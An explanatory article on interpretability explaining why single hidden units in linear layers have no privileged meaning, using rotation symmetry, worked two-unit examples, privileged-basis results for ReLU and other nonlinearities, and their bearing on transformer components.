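# Why single hidden units have no special meaning in a linear layer

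## What are hidden units, directions and bases?

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and a hidden unit is one number in a hidden layer's list. People trying to understand trained networks have often studied these units one at a time. For example, they find a unit that is active on pictures of dogs and treat it as the place where the network represents dogs. Whether this makes sense depends on the layer. If the operations that produce a layer's numbers and the operations that use them are all linear, anyone can rotate the layer's coordinates and adjust the weights to match without changing any output, so what one unit appears to mean depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

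### Layers, units and directions

A typical layer takes a list of numbers x and multiplies it by a matrix W, whose entries are the weights that training sets. Each entry of the product is a weighted sum of the entries of x. The layer usually adds a constant vector b as well, the bias, and if it stops there it is linear (strictly speaking affine, because of the bias). Many layers go on to apply an elementwise nonlinearity, a nonlinear function σ that acts on each entry separately and takes no account of the others. ReLU is a simple and common example: it leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. In symbols, the layer computes either

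h = Wx + b  or  h = σ(Wx + b).

The list h is the layer's activation vector for that input. It is a point in activation space, which has one axis per hidden unit, so the space is a plane for a layer with two units and has a thousand dimensions for a layer with a thousand. A dataset becomes a cloud of points in this space, one for each input.

To read unit i is to take the i-th entry of h. The same number comes out of an inner product, the operation that multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Let e_i be the vector with a 1 in place i and zeros everywhere else, so that it points along the i-th axis. Then

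h_i = ⟨h, e_i⟩.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) uses this notation to describe how researchers find the images that activate a unit most. They search the available images for those whose activation vectors have the largest inner product with e_i. The paper then replaces e_i with an arbitrary vector v, and the same procedure finds the images whose activation vectors have the largest inner product with v.

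A vector v used in this way is called a direction. If v has length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v, or how far h lies along the line through v. In a layer with two units, the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.6 times the first unit's value plus 0.8 times the second's, which is one number per input, just as a single unit gives. A plane contains infinitely many directions, of which e_1 and e_2 are only two, and the inner product is computed the same way for all of them. Any reason to pay more attention to the axis directions must come from something other than this calculation.

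### Changing the basis

A basis is a set of axes for describing vectors. It has as many axes as the space has dimensions, and no axis is a combination of the others, so every vector has exactly one list of coordinates. The standard basis has one axis per hidden unit.

Two dots on a sheet of paper can represent the activation vectors for two inputs, with a transparent grid on top giving their coordinates. Input A starts at (3, 1) and input B at (1, 3). Turning the grid 45 degrees anticlockwise leaves the dots where they are, but the first axis now runs along the old diagonal (1, 1), and the coordinates become (2.83, −1.41) for A and (2.83, 1.41) for B. The first coordinate, which differed between A and B on the old grid, is now the same for both, and only the second coordinate differs.

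| | Input A | Input B | Lengths | Inner product of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard axes | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 3.16 and 3.16 | 6 |
| Axes turned by 45 degrees | (2.83, −1.41) | (2.83, 1.41) | 3.16 and 3.16 | 6 |
| First coordinate replaced by the sum of both | (4, 1) | (4, 3) | 4.12 and 5 | 19 |

Turning the grid is a rotation, which preserves lengths and angles, and therefore inner products. In matrix terms, a rotation is an orthogonal matrix Q, meaning that QᵀQ is the identity, so ⟨Qa, Qb⟩ = aᵀQᵀQb = aᵀb = ⟨a, b⟩. Reflections are also orthogonal, and "rotation" here includes them.

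The last row of the table shows a change of basis that is not a rotation. It replaces the first coordinate with the sum of the two and keeps the second. Subtracting the second coordinate from the new first one recovers the original, so no information is lost, but the grid is now skewed and the two inputs no longer have equal lengths. Any reversible linear change is called an invertible linear map, and is given by a matrix M with an inverse M⁻¹. Rotations are invertible linear maps, but most invertible linear maps also stretch or shear the space. Unlike a rotation, a general invertible map can change the angle between two directions or the distance between two activation vectors, so the distinction matters when measuring either.

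In both cases, each new coordinate is still a projection of h onto a direction, up to a scale factor, because the i-th coordinate of Mh is the inner product of h with the i-th row of M. Changing the basis therefore replaces one set of directions with another, and the new first "unit" is a direction that already existed in the space before the change.

### Features

Researchers hope that some directions correspond to features. Loosely, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a dog or the fact that a text is in French. A more precise definition has proved difficult to find. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first, any function of the input, would count "cat plus car" as a feature just as much as "cat", although it looks more like a mixture of two features. The second, any property that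 humans understand, would exclude properties that networks have learned but people have not discovered. They leaned towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but admitted that it was slightly circular.

Usage of "feature" still varies. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, linear directions, elements of a learned dictionary and components of a circuit as things called features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space, which puts it inside the network rather than in the input. It is less confusing to use "feature" for the property of the input and to treat the direction, if there is one, as the network's representation of that property.

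The simplest form of that relationship is a sum. In what Elhage and colleagues call a linear representation, each feature has its own direction, and an input that has two features with strengths x_1 and x_2 produces the activation vector x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2, where W_1 and W_2 are the two directions. If those directions are perpendicular and have length one, projecting the activation vector onto W_1 returns x_1 exactly, whether or not W_1 lies along an axis.

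### How researchers interpret a unit

Researchers usually run a large set of inputs through the network, pick out the ones on which the unit is most active, and name what those inputs share. Then they switch the unit off and see what the network gets wrong.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, did both on an image classifier trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. A unit in such a network is a filter that produces a value at every position in the image. For each unit, they marked the regions where its value was in the top 1 percent and compared those regions with the outlines of 1,825 visual concepts. The concept with the best overlap became the unit's label. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer was labelled "airplane", although no training image had carried that label. On a separate image collection, a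 simple threshold on this one unit told airplanes from other objects with 85.6 percent balanced accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But the label fits only loosely, because the area where the unit was highly active and an airplane was present was only 9 percent of the area where either was true.

In the second step, they forced units to output zero, without retraining the network. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts had labels related to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 64.0 percent when those four were switched off, and to 53.5 percent, close to chance, when the top twenty were. Accuracy over all 365 classes hardly changed.

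Researchers call this step ablation. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) defines it as clamping a unit's activity to a fixed value, and describes the unit as a "coordinate-aligned single direction". Ablation also works on other directions. For any direction v of length one, replacing h with h − ⟨h, v⟩v removes the activation vector's component along v and leaves the rest unchanged. When v is e_i, this sets unit i to zero.

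The two steps also correspond to two senses of "meaning". One is correlation, where the unit's value tracks some property of the input. The other is a causal role, where changing the value changes the output in a way related to that property. A unit could track airplanes perfectly without any later layer using it. Barez and colleagues require both before they attach a concept to a neuron. In their example, a neuron for "blue" should be strongly active on the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and manipulating it should push the model's output towards or away from blue things.

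The inputs that activate a direction can be a poor guide to its effect on the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a direction in a language model that was most active on sentences about business and competition. Amplifying it made the model produce text about war. Trade wars and bidding wars connect the two observations, but neither would have suggested the other. The paper also compares descriptions based on the most activating inputs with descriptions based on effects on the output, across four language models. Input-based descriptions better predicted which inputs activate a neuron or direction, while output-based descriptions better predicted what amplifying it does, with gaps that reached 15 to 30 percent. Most automated labelling of language models relies on activating inputs alone,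 so a published label for a unit usually describes what the unit's activity correlates with in the input.

### The parts of a transformer

Much of the argument about units and axes concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). The residual stream is a running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head multiplies the residual stream by matrices to compute a query, a key and a value for each token. To update a token, the head takes the inner product of that token's query with the key of each token it can draw on. These inner products determine how much weight each of those tokens gets, and the head passes along their values in proportion to the weights. MLP neurons sit in a separate block, the multi-layer perceptron,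 which multiplies the residual stream by one matrix, applies a nonlinearity to each entry separately, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the stream. Normalisation rescales the residual-stream vector before a block reads it. LayerNorm, a common variant, also subtracts the average of the entries and applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" only for a value that comes out of an elementwise nonlinearity, and "unit" or "dimension" for any other individual value. By that convention, an MLP block has neurons and the residual stream has only units.

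### Privileged bases

The convention rests on the idea of a privileged basis, whose axes may differ systematically from random directions because of the architecture or the training process. The term comes from the transformer circuits work at the AI company Anthropic. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) applied it to cases where some aspect of the architecture, such as ReLU, encourages features to line up with the axes. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explained that an elementwise nonlinearity acts on one particular set of coordinates, which "breaks the symmetry" between those axes and all other directions.

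Even in a privileged basis, features can lie at an angle to the axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) treats having a privileged basis only as a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable at all. The privileged axes can also differ from the standard ones. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) used activation functions built to act along a different set of axes, and after training the activation vectors clustered around those axes instead.

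The 2021 definition referred only to architecture. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) also considered training. It investigated why individual coordinates of the residual stream stand out in real models, even though the mathematical account of the architecture gives no reason to expect this.

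## Why can a linear hidden layer be rotated without changing the network?

Any rotation of a linear layer's activation vectors leaves the network's output unchanged if the weights that take those vectors as input are adjusted to undo it. A network with two hidden units can show how such a rotation affects labels and ablations.

### The derivation

Take a network with one linear hidden layer and, for now, no biases. The first matrix, W_1, turns the input x into the activation vector h = W_1 x. The second, W_2, turns h into the output, so the network computes

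f(x) = W_2 W_1 x.

Now choose any rotation Q of the activation space. Replace W_1 with QW_1, and replace W_2 with W_2Q⁻¹, where Q⁻¹ is the reverse rotation. The new hidden layer produces QW_1x = Qh, which is the old activation vector after rotation. The new output is

(W_2Q⁻¹)(QW_1)x = W_2(Q⁻¹Q)W_1x = W_2W_1x = f(x).

The rotation and its reverse cancel for every input x, so the rotated network has the same accuracy as the original on every dataset and responds the same way to any small change in the input. Someone who can only feed in inputs and look at outputs cannot tell the two versions apart, except perhaps by rounding errors in the last digits.

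*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) uses this derivation to argue that a single neuron in such a network could represent any feature while the outputs stay the same. After the rotation, the value of unit i is the inner product of h with the i-th row of Q. Every direction of length one is the i-th row of some rotation, so a suitable Q can make unit i represent any direction in the layer. However, a rotation can only give the unit a feature that some direction in the layer already carries. If h contains x_1 and x_2 separately, for example, some rotation makes a unit equal to a weighted sum of them, but none makes a unit equal to their product.

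The derivation uses only the fact that Q⁻¹Q is the identity, so any invertible linear map M would also work. For a layer with 1,000 units, there are 499,500 independent angles to choose for a rotation and a million matrix entries to choose for an invertible map.

If the hidden layer adds a constant bias vector b_1, the new version adds Qb_1 instead. The rest of the network can be nonlinear, so x can come out of one nonlinear block and f(x) can go into another. Every matrix that writes to the layer needs the factor Q, and every matrix that reads from it needs Q⁻¹. The argument fails if there is a nonlinearity between writing and reading, such as a ReLU on each entry of h, because rotating a vector and then zeroing its negative entries gives a different result from zeroing them first and then rotating. When Brown and colleagues randomly rotated the layers of a nonlinear image classifier, retraining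 the later layers did not recover the lost accuracy.

### A network with two hidden units

Suppose x_1 is 1 if a picture contains a dog and 0 if it does not, and x_2 does the same for snow. The first matrix doubles x_1 and leaves x_2 alone, so its rows are (2, 0) and (0, 1). The second matrix adds the two hidden values together, so W_2 = (1, 1). The hidden units are then

h_1 = 2x_1 and h_2 = x_2,

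and the output is 2x_1 + x_2. Anyone who labels units by the inputs that activate them would call the first unit "dog" and the second "snow".

Now rotate the activation vectors by 45 degrees anticlockwise, which has the same effect on the coordinates as turning the grid clockwise underneath them. The rows of Q are (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), where 0.71 is short for 1/√2. The new hidden units are

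h'_1 = 0.71(h_1 − h_2) = 1.41x_1 − 0.71x_2

h'_2 = 0.71(h_1 + h_2) = 1.41x_1 + 0.71x_2,

and the output weights change from (1, 1) to (0, 1.41), or exactly (0, √2).

| Picture | Input | Original hidden vector | Rotated hidden vector | Output of both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, no snow | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) | 2 |
| Snow, no dog | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 1 |
| Dog and snow | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (0.71, 2.12) | 3 |

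The first unit used to have the same value for both pictures with a dog. Now it is highest for the dog without snow and negative for snow alone, so the same labelling procedure would give it a label like "dog but not snow". Both the old and new labels are correct for the version of the network they describe. The second unit's value, which did not depend on dogs before, is now the network's output divided by √2.

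The rotated version also shows that a correct label for what a unit responds to may explain nothing about the output. Its first unit has an output weight of zero, so we could replace that unit's incoming weights with any others and the output would still be 2x_1 + x_2.

We can also see where this freedom comes from by counting weights. The network has six weights, four in W_1 and two in W_2, but the function 2x_1 + x_2 has only two coefficients. That leaves four degrees of freedom, which is the number of entries in an invertible two-by-two matrix.

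### Removing a unit

Ablation, like labelling, gives different results for the two versions, even though it measures an effect on the output. Both versions output 3 for the picture with both a dog and snow. Setting unit 1 to zero lowers the output to 1 in the original version, where only unit 2's contribution remains, but leaves it at 3 in the rotated version.

Other axes give different answers. The last row of the table below uses a shear, an invertible map that adds 98 times the second coordinate to the first and leaves the second unchanged.

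| Version | Hidden vector for input (1, 1) | Output weights | Output without unit 1 | Output without unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Rotated 45° anticlockwise | (0.71, 2.12) | (0, 1.41) | 3 | 0 |
| Rotated 45° clockwise | (2.12, −0.71) | (1.41, 0) | 0 | 3 |
| Sheared | (100, 1) | (1, −97) | −97 | 100 |

The two units' contributions add up to 3 in every row, but each unit's share depends on the axes. Rotations alone can put unit 1's contribution anywhere between about −0.08 and 3.08, and shears can give it any value. If the shear adds k times the second coordinate to the first, unit 1 contributes 2 + k and unit 2 contributes 1 − k, so someone could choose k to make unit 1 look essential or harmful.

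When the layer has biases, the zero point of each unit is also arbitrary. If we add 5 to the first unit's bias in the original version and subtract 5 from the output, the function is unchanged. For the same picture, unit 1 now has the value 7, and setting it to zero changes the output from 3 to −4, instead of to 1 as before. Replacing the unit's value with its average over a dataset avoids this problem, because the average also moves by 5, but it does not help with rotations.

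The original ablation can still be performed in the rotated network, but it no longer acts on a single unit. The old first axis has become the direction (0.71, 0.71). The rotated activation vector (0.71, 2.12) has a component of length 2 along it, and subtracting that component leaves (−0.71, 0.71). Multiplying by the output weights gives 1, the same result as removing unit 1 before the rotation. An ablation experiment on a linear layer therefore measures the effect of removing a particular direction. Reporting the result as the importance of "unit 1" is misleading, because after a rotation that name refers to a different direction.

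### Units and patterns in early connectionism

*Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986), a two-volume work on networks of simple processing units as models of the mind, includes a chapter by Paul Smolensky on the neural and conceptual interpretation of such models. A neural description gives the value of each unit. A conceptual description can treat each concept as a pattern of activity spread over many units and specify how strongly each pattern is present.

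For a linear network, these two descriptions have the same mathematical form if the patterns form a basis. In that case, an invertible matrix M converts the list of unit values h into the list of pattern strengths p = Mh. If the network updates its units from h to Ah, where A is a fixed matrix, the pattern strengths change from p to MAM⁻¹p, which is also multiplication by a fixed matrix. Someone shown both update rules could not tell from their form which one described the units.

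A few years later, the same freedom appeared in a result about training. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, studied linear networks with one hidden layer, including linear autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input through a hidden layer that is usually narrower. They noted that many people found linear networks uninteresting because one can always multiply the matrices together and drop the hidden layer. They studied these networks anyway, partly to understand the internal representation, meaning what the hidden layer does with the data.

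Their main theorem concerns the squared difference between the network's output and its target. Under mild conditions on the data, an autoencoder with p hidden units has only one overall map that minimises this error. That map projects each input onto the subspace spanned by the p directions along which the data vary most. Principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising data with fewer numbers, finds the same directions. Every other point where the error is flat is a saddle point, from which some change of weights reduces the error further, so there are no poor local minima.

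The theorem fixes the map but not the weights. Let U be the matrix whose columns are the p principal directions. At the best solution,

W_1 = C⁻¹Uᵀ and W_2 = UC,

where C can be any invertible p-by-p matrix. When C is the identity, each hidden unit computes one principal component. For most other choices, each unit computes a mixture of several, and the reconstruction of every input is the same as before.

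For example, suppose each input consists of three uncorrelated measurements that average zero and have variances of 9, 4 and 1, and the autoencoder has two hidden units. The best it can do is keep the first two measurements and lose the third, with an average squared error of 1. If C is the identity, the first hidden unit copies the first measurement and has a variance of 9, while the second has a variance of 4, so the first unit seems more important. If C is a 45-degree rotation, both units have a variance of 6.5 and seem equally important, but the error is still 1.

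Baldi and Hornik expected that gradient descent would usually end up with a C that looked rather random. They offered this as the main reason why earlier simulations had not revealed the connection with principal component analysis, and why the work in trained networks seemed to be spread evenly over the hidden units. Their expectation fitted other people's simulations, but they did not prove it, and their theorem does not determine which C training will find.

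By contrast, the theorem does determine exactly how well the autoencoder will reconstruct a new input. The length of the error is the distance from that input to the principal subspace, which can be computed without knowing C. The ambiguity nearly disappears with a single hidden unit, because mixing needs at least two. C is then just a non-zero number, so the unit must compute the first principal component up to scale and sign.

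### Word vectors

Word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words in a language model, have the same symmetry. In a simple model, each word a has a vector u_a, and each word b has a second vector v_b for its role as a neighbour. The inner product ⟨u_a, v_b⟩ is the model's score for finding b near a. This is the same two-matrix network, where the input selects a word, the columns of W_1 are the vectors u, and the rows of W_2 are the vectors v. The model may then turn the scores into probabilities with a nonlinear function, but this happens after the second matrix, so it does not affect the argument.

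Apply an invertible map M to every u, and the transpose of M⁻¹ to every v. Then

⟨Mu, (M⁻¹)ᵀv⟩ = uᵀMᵀ(M⁻¹)ᵀv = uᵀv = ⟨u, v⟩,

so all the scores survive. For example, let u = (3, 1) and v = (1, 3), with a score of 6, and let M replace the first coordinate with the sum of both. Then u becomes (4, 1), v becomes (1, 2), and the score is still 4 + 2 = 6.

This works only if the two sets of vectors change in different ways. If both vectors in the inner product come from the same set, as when people measure the similarity of two words by ⟨u_a, u_b⟩, then in general only rotations preserve every score, because MᵀM has to be the identity.

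Szegedy and colleagues were referring to this symmetry when they wrote that word vectors are stable up to a rotation, and that their individual units are therefore unlikely to contain semantic information. They did not derive the first claim, but it follows from the line above for a model that depends only on inner products. The second claim also requires that training is equally likely to produce any of the rotated versions. Elhage and colleagues describe a broader change. If you apply a random linear map to the word vectors and its inverse to the weights that follow, you get an identical model with completely different coordinates.

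None of this makes word vectors meaningless. In a well-known example, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives the vector for "queen", at least approximately. A rotation Q respects this arithmetic, because

Q(king) − Q(man) + Q(woman) = Q(king − man + woman),

and since Q preserves distances, the nearest word to the result is the same as before. The relation between the four words holds in every rotated version, even though every coordinate of every word may have changed.

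### What a claim about one unit describes

For a given set of weights, a hidden unit has a definite value for each input. In the original dog-and-snow network, unit 1 responds only to dogs and has the value 2 when both a dog and snow are present. In the rotated network, unit 1 no longer responds only to dogs, although the network computes the same function. "Unit 1 responds only to dogs" therefore describes one set of weights, not the function they compute. In both networks, a dog adds twice as much to the output as snow does, which can be checked without looking at the hidden layer.

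A unit in a linear layer can still have meaning. In the original network, for example, each unit lines up perfectly with one property of the picture. The algebra shows only that a linear architecture gives no reason to expect this alignment, since for every version that has it, infinitely many others lack it and work equally well. Training may still favour some axes over others. General invertible maps can also make the geometry of the activation vectors almost arbitrary, so the problem extends beyond the choice of axes.

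### The objection from the actual weights

A natural objection is that training produces only one of these equivalent networks, and unit 1 is part of it. The unit's values are real and ablating it has real effects, while nobody has built the rotated alternatives. On this view, the units are as real as anything else in the model, and we have no more reason to doubt them because other versions are possible than to doubt a particular brain cell because other brains are possible.

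The premises are right, but they apply equally to every other direction. Take the direction (0.6, 0.8) in the original network. For the picture with a dog and snow, h = (2, 1), and its projection onto this direction is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Removing that component from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), and the output drops from 3 to 0.2. These numbers are as definite as the ones for unit 1, and they come from the same trained weights, without rotating the network. If being real were enough to make something worth interpreting, every direction in the layer would be worth interpreting.

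The objection holds for someone who cares about a particular set of weights. An engineer who wants to shrink the rotated dog-and-snow network can delete its first unit without any loss, though this isn't true of the original network. Similarly, a program that monitors a model by reading one unit works until someone changes the basis. After that, it has to read the corresponding direction in the new coordinates.

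The objection supports interpreting units in general only if there is a reason for training to line up meaningful properties with the axes. Some learning rules do pick out a particular solution. Baldi and Hornik point to Erkki Oja's earlier work on a single linear unit trained with a constrained form of Hebbian learning. In Hebbian learning, a connection grows stronger when the units at its two ends are active together. Oja's rule leads the unit to the direction of greatest variation in its inputs, which is what the first hidden unit of a linear autoencoder computes if C happens to be the identity. Baldi and Hornik expected no such neat outcome from ordinary gradient descent on several units.

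Comparing separate training runs is one way to look for a preference, but the results need careful interpretation. In an experiment in Rumelhart and McClelland's book, a small network learned to tell the letter T from the letter C wherever it appeared. The hidden units detected vertical bars in one run, diagonal bars in another, and how compact the letter was in a third. That network was nonlinear, and these were different ways of solving the problem. In a linear layer, the units of two runs could look just as different even if one run's activation vectors were only a rotation of the other's. Comparing the layers unit by unit would not reveal this, so one would have to search for a rotation that matches them.

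## When is a hidden unit well defined?

The rotation argument requires that there be no nonlinearity between the matrix that writes to a layer and the matrix that reads from it. Most networks have one there in at least some layers, and it removes most of the freedom to change the axes. How much freedom remains depends on the nonlinearity, and we can work it out from a single equation.

### A test for any nonlinearity

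Let z = W_1x + b_1 be the pre-activation vector, the list of numbers that enters the nonlinearity σ. The network computes W_2σ(z). Suppose we apply an invertible matrix A before the nonlinearity, by changing W_1 to AW_1 and b_1 to Ab_1, so that the layer produces σ(Az). This is harmless if some invertible matrix B, the same one for every input, satisfies

σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for all z.

We can then replace W_2 with W_2B⁻¹, and the output is W_2B⁻¹σ(Az) = W_2B⁻¹Bσ(z) = W_2σ(z), as before.

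Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call the set of matrices A that pass this test the intertwiner group of σ. They calculated it for several common functions:

| Nonlinearity | Changes A that pass | Matching B |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (a linear layer) | Every invertible map | A |
| ReLU | Reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number | A |
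| Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of zeroing them | Same as ReLU | A |
| Sigmoid, which squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1 | Reordering only | A |
| GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU | Reordering only | A |
| Gaussian bump, proportional to exp(−z²/2) | Reordering and flipping signs | A without its minus signs |
| Power z^d, with d at least 2 | Reordering and multiplying by any non-zero number | A with each entry raised to the power d |

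Only the first row allows arbitrary rotations. In all the others, A can reorder the units and perhaps rescale them or flip their signs, but it can't mix two units.

Godfrey and colleagues prove that the same holds for any σ whose graph is not a straight line, provided it has a derivative at all but finitely many points. Differentiating both sides of the criterion with respect to z_j gives, for row i,

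σ'(a_i1 z_1 + … + a_in z_n) a_ij = b_ij σ'(z_j).

We pick a j for which a_ij is not zero and hold z_j at a value where σ' is not zero, so the right-hand side is constant. If row i had a second non-zero entry a_ik, varying z_k would change the number inside σ' on the left. Since σ' is not constant, the left-hand side would then change while the right-hand side did not. So each row of A has exactly one non-zero entry.

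The test identifies only exact symmetries. It does not measure how much any other change would affect what the network computes, so it can mislead. For example, a leaky ReLU that multiplies negative numbers by 0.99 fails the test for rotations just as ReLU does, even though it is almost linear and a rotation before it barely changes the network's output.

### The proof for ReLU

For ReLU, three kinds of test vector are enough, all built from the axis vectors e_j.

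Start with z = −e_j. ReLU turns this into the zero vector, so the right-hand side of the criterion is zero. The left-hand side is ReLU(−Ae_j), which is zero only if column j of A has no negative entries. This holds for every j, so A has no negative entries.

Next, take z = e_j. ReLU doesn't change e_j, so the right-hand side is column j of B. The left-hand side is column j of A, because ReLU doesn't change a column with no negative entries. The columns match for every j, so B = A.

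Finally, take z = e_j − e_k for two different units. ReLU removes the second part, so row i of the criterion says

max(0, a_ij − a_ik) = a_ij.

If a_ij is positive, this forces a_ik to be zero. So no row can have two non-zero entries, and since A is invertible, each row and each column has exactly one. A therefore only reorders the units and multiplies each by a positive number. Every such matrix commutes with ReLU, because ReLU(az) = a ReLU(z) when a is positive. For example, swapping two units and doubling one of them sends (z_1, z_2) to (z_2, 2z_1), and applying ReLU before or after this map gives the same result.

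A small example shows what goes wrong with a rotation. Let the pre-activations be (1, −1) and let the output be the sum of the two units, so W_2 = (1, 1). ReLU gives (1, 0), and the output is 1. Now rotate the pre-activations by 45 degrees anticlockwise, apply ReLU, and rotate back:

- The rotation turns (1, −1) into (1.41, 0).
- ReLU does nothing, because neither entry is negative.
- The reverse rotation restores (1, −1), and the output is 0.

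No choice of W_2 can repair this, because the rotation makes ReLU discard different information. In the original network, ReLU turns the pre-activation vectors (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the outputs are 1 and 0. After the rotation, the vectors are (−1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41), and ReLU turns both into (0, 0). Every later layer then gives the same output for both inputs, however it is trained.

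### What the test fixes about a unit

Under this test, unit 7 of a ReLU layer can become unit 12, and all its values can double, but it cannot become a combination of other units. Those two changes don't affect most of what researchers do with units. Multiplying a unit by a positive number doesn't change which inputs activate it most, so a label based on those inputs stays the same. Setting the unit to zero also has the same effect on the output, because we divide its outgoing weights by the same number. ReLU also fixes the zero point. In a linear layer we could add 5 to a unit's bias and correct for it later, but with ReLU this would change which inputs give the unit a value of zero.

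The raw size of a unit's values still means little by itself. If one ReLU unit averages 10 and another averages 0.1, we could make their averages equal by rescaling, so a comparison has to account for the outgoing weights.

Godfrey and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction, that we can recover the axes from the symmetries. ReLU's allowed changes are exactly the invertible maps that send the set of positive half-axes to itself. These changes can only permute the half-axes, but they can move any direction off the axes to infinitely many others. For example, doubling the first unit moves the diagonal (1, 1) in a plane to (2, 1), tripling it moves the diagonal to (3, 1), and so on. A linear layer has no finite set of directions that its allowed changes only permute, because they can move any direction to any other.

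### Rotating after the nonlinearity

It matters whether a rotation comes before or after σ. If we compute h = σ(z) and then apply a rotation Q, the next layer can always undo it by using W_2Q⁻¹ in place of W_2, since W_2Q⁻¹Qh = W_2h whatever σ is. The next layer would work just as well with the rotated version of h, so it doesn't by itself give us a reason to prefer the original coordinates.

The difference is that the rotated values are no longer outputs of ReLU. If h = (0, 1), the 45-degree rotation gives (−0.71, 0.71), and no ReLU unit can have the value −0.71. We can't absorb Q into W_1 either, because ReLU is applied between them. To build the rotated version, we would have to add a new matrix between ReLU and W_2, which would change the architecture and not just the weights.

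The shape of the data can also reveal the original axes. With two ReLU units, every activation vector lies in the quadrant where both coordinates are zero or positive, and the edges of that quadrant are the unit axes. After a rotation, the points lie in a tilted quadrant. Someone who saw only the rotated points could find the original axes from the edges of this quadrant if enough points lie on or near them.

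The network itself determines the axes of a ReLU layer, unlike those of a linear layer, which we can choose. Features in a ReLU layer may still lie along other directions, and whether its units are easier to interpret than those directions is an empirical question.

### Can later layers learn to undo a rotation?

The algebra rules out an exact repair, but retraining might still recover most of a network's accuracy. Two experiments tested this on small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes.

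Godfrey and colleagues trained a simple five-layer convolutional network to about 87 percent accuracy. They then changed the basis of one layer just before its ReLU, froze that layer and all earlier ones, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs (passes through the training data), as many as in the original training. The change was either a random reordering of the units with random positive rescaling, which has the same effect before or after ReLU, or a random rotation. Over ten repetitions, accuracy fell significantly less with reordering and rescaling than with rotation.

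The comparison is useful because both conditions scramble the numbers that the later layers receive. If the only problem were that later layers adapt poorly to unfamiliar inputs, reordering and rescaling should have hurt performance as well.

In a harsher test, Brown and colleagues started from a network of the same type with 92 percent accuracy, rotated the first layer's pre-activations, froze that layer and retrained the rest. Then they did the same to the second layer, and so on through the network. The error grew as they went deeper, and the increase was similar to that in a network whose first layers they had frozen at random starting weights. Rotating a single layer also raised the error significantly, and more so for deeper layers.

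So a random rotation before the nonlinearity can destroy about as much as training had gained in those layers. The experiments show that a trained layer's weights depend on the axes along which its nonlinearity acts, but not that the network needed those particular axes from the start. If a fixed rotation had stood in front of ReLU throughout training, the weights before it could have learned to include the reverse rotation, and the network could have computed all the same functions.

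The axes also don't have to represent the same features in every training run. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another through a small trainable layer. When that layer could be any linear map plus a bias, the combined network was nearly as accurate as the originals. When it could only reorder and rescale units, accuracy fell further, though by less than 10 percentage points at all but one of the layers tested. If the two networks had the same units in a different order, the restricted layer should have done as well as the general one. Brown and colleagues matched units one to one and found even less agreement. Except in the narrowest networks, the best matching between two trained networks had a lower correlation than the best matching between two untrained ones.

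### Which parts of a transformer have well-defined units?

A transformer contains both kinds of layer, so the answer changes from one part to the next.

MLP neurons are the outputs of an elementwise nonlinearity, so their axes are fixed. With GELU, only their order is strictly arbitrary, but positive rescaling also nearly preserves the layer's function, because GELU approaches ReLU for large inputs. For standard normal inputs, Godfrey and colleagues estimated that the rescaling error grows by about 0.13 per unit of the scaling factor when that factor is large.

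Many recent language models use gated MLPs, which compute two lists of numbers from the residual stream, apply a nonlinearity called SiLU to one of them, and multiply the two lists entry by entry. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which looks for rotations that make language models easier to store at low precision, notes that a rotation fails here for two separate reasons. SiLU acts on each entry separately, and so does the multiplication. The multiplication is an obstacle even without SiLU. For example, if both lists are (1, 1), their product is (1, 1). Rotating both lists by 45 degrees anticlockwise turns each into (0, 1.41), and their product is then (0, 2), but rotating the original product gives (0, 1.41).

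Gating introduces a new ambiguity, however. We can multiply an entry of the list that skips SiLU by any non-zero number and divide the neuron's outgoing weights by the same number without changing the model's output. If that number is −1, every value of the neuron changes sign. The inputs that give a gated neuron its most positive values and those that give it its most negative values are therefore equally good candidates for a label.

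Every block reads from and writes to the residual stream through matrices, so, by the linear argument, we can rotate the stream by any Q. The token embeddings count as writing to the stream, and the last matrix, which produces the next-token scores, counts as reading from it.

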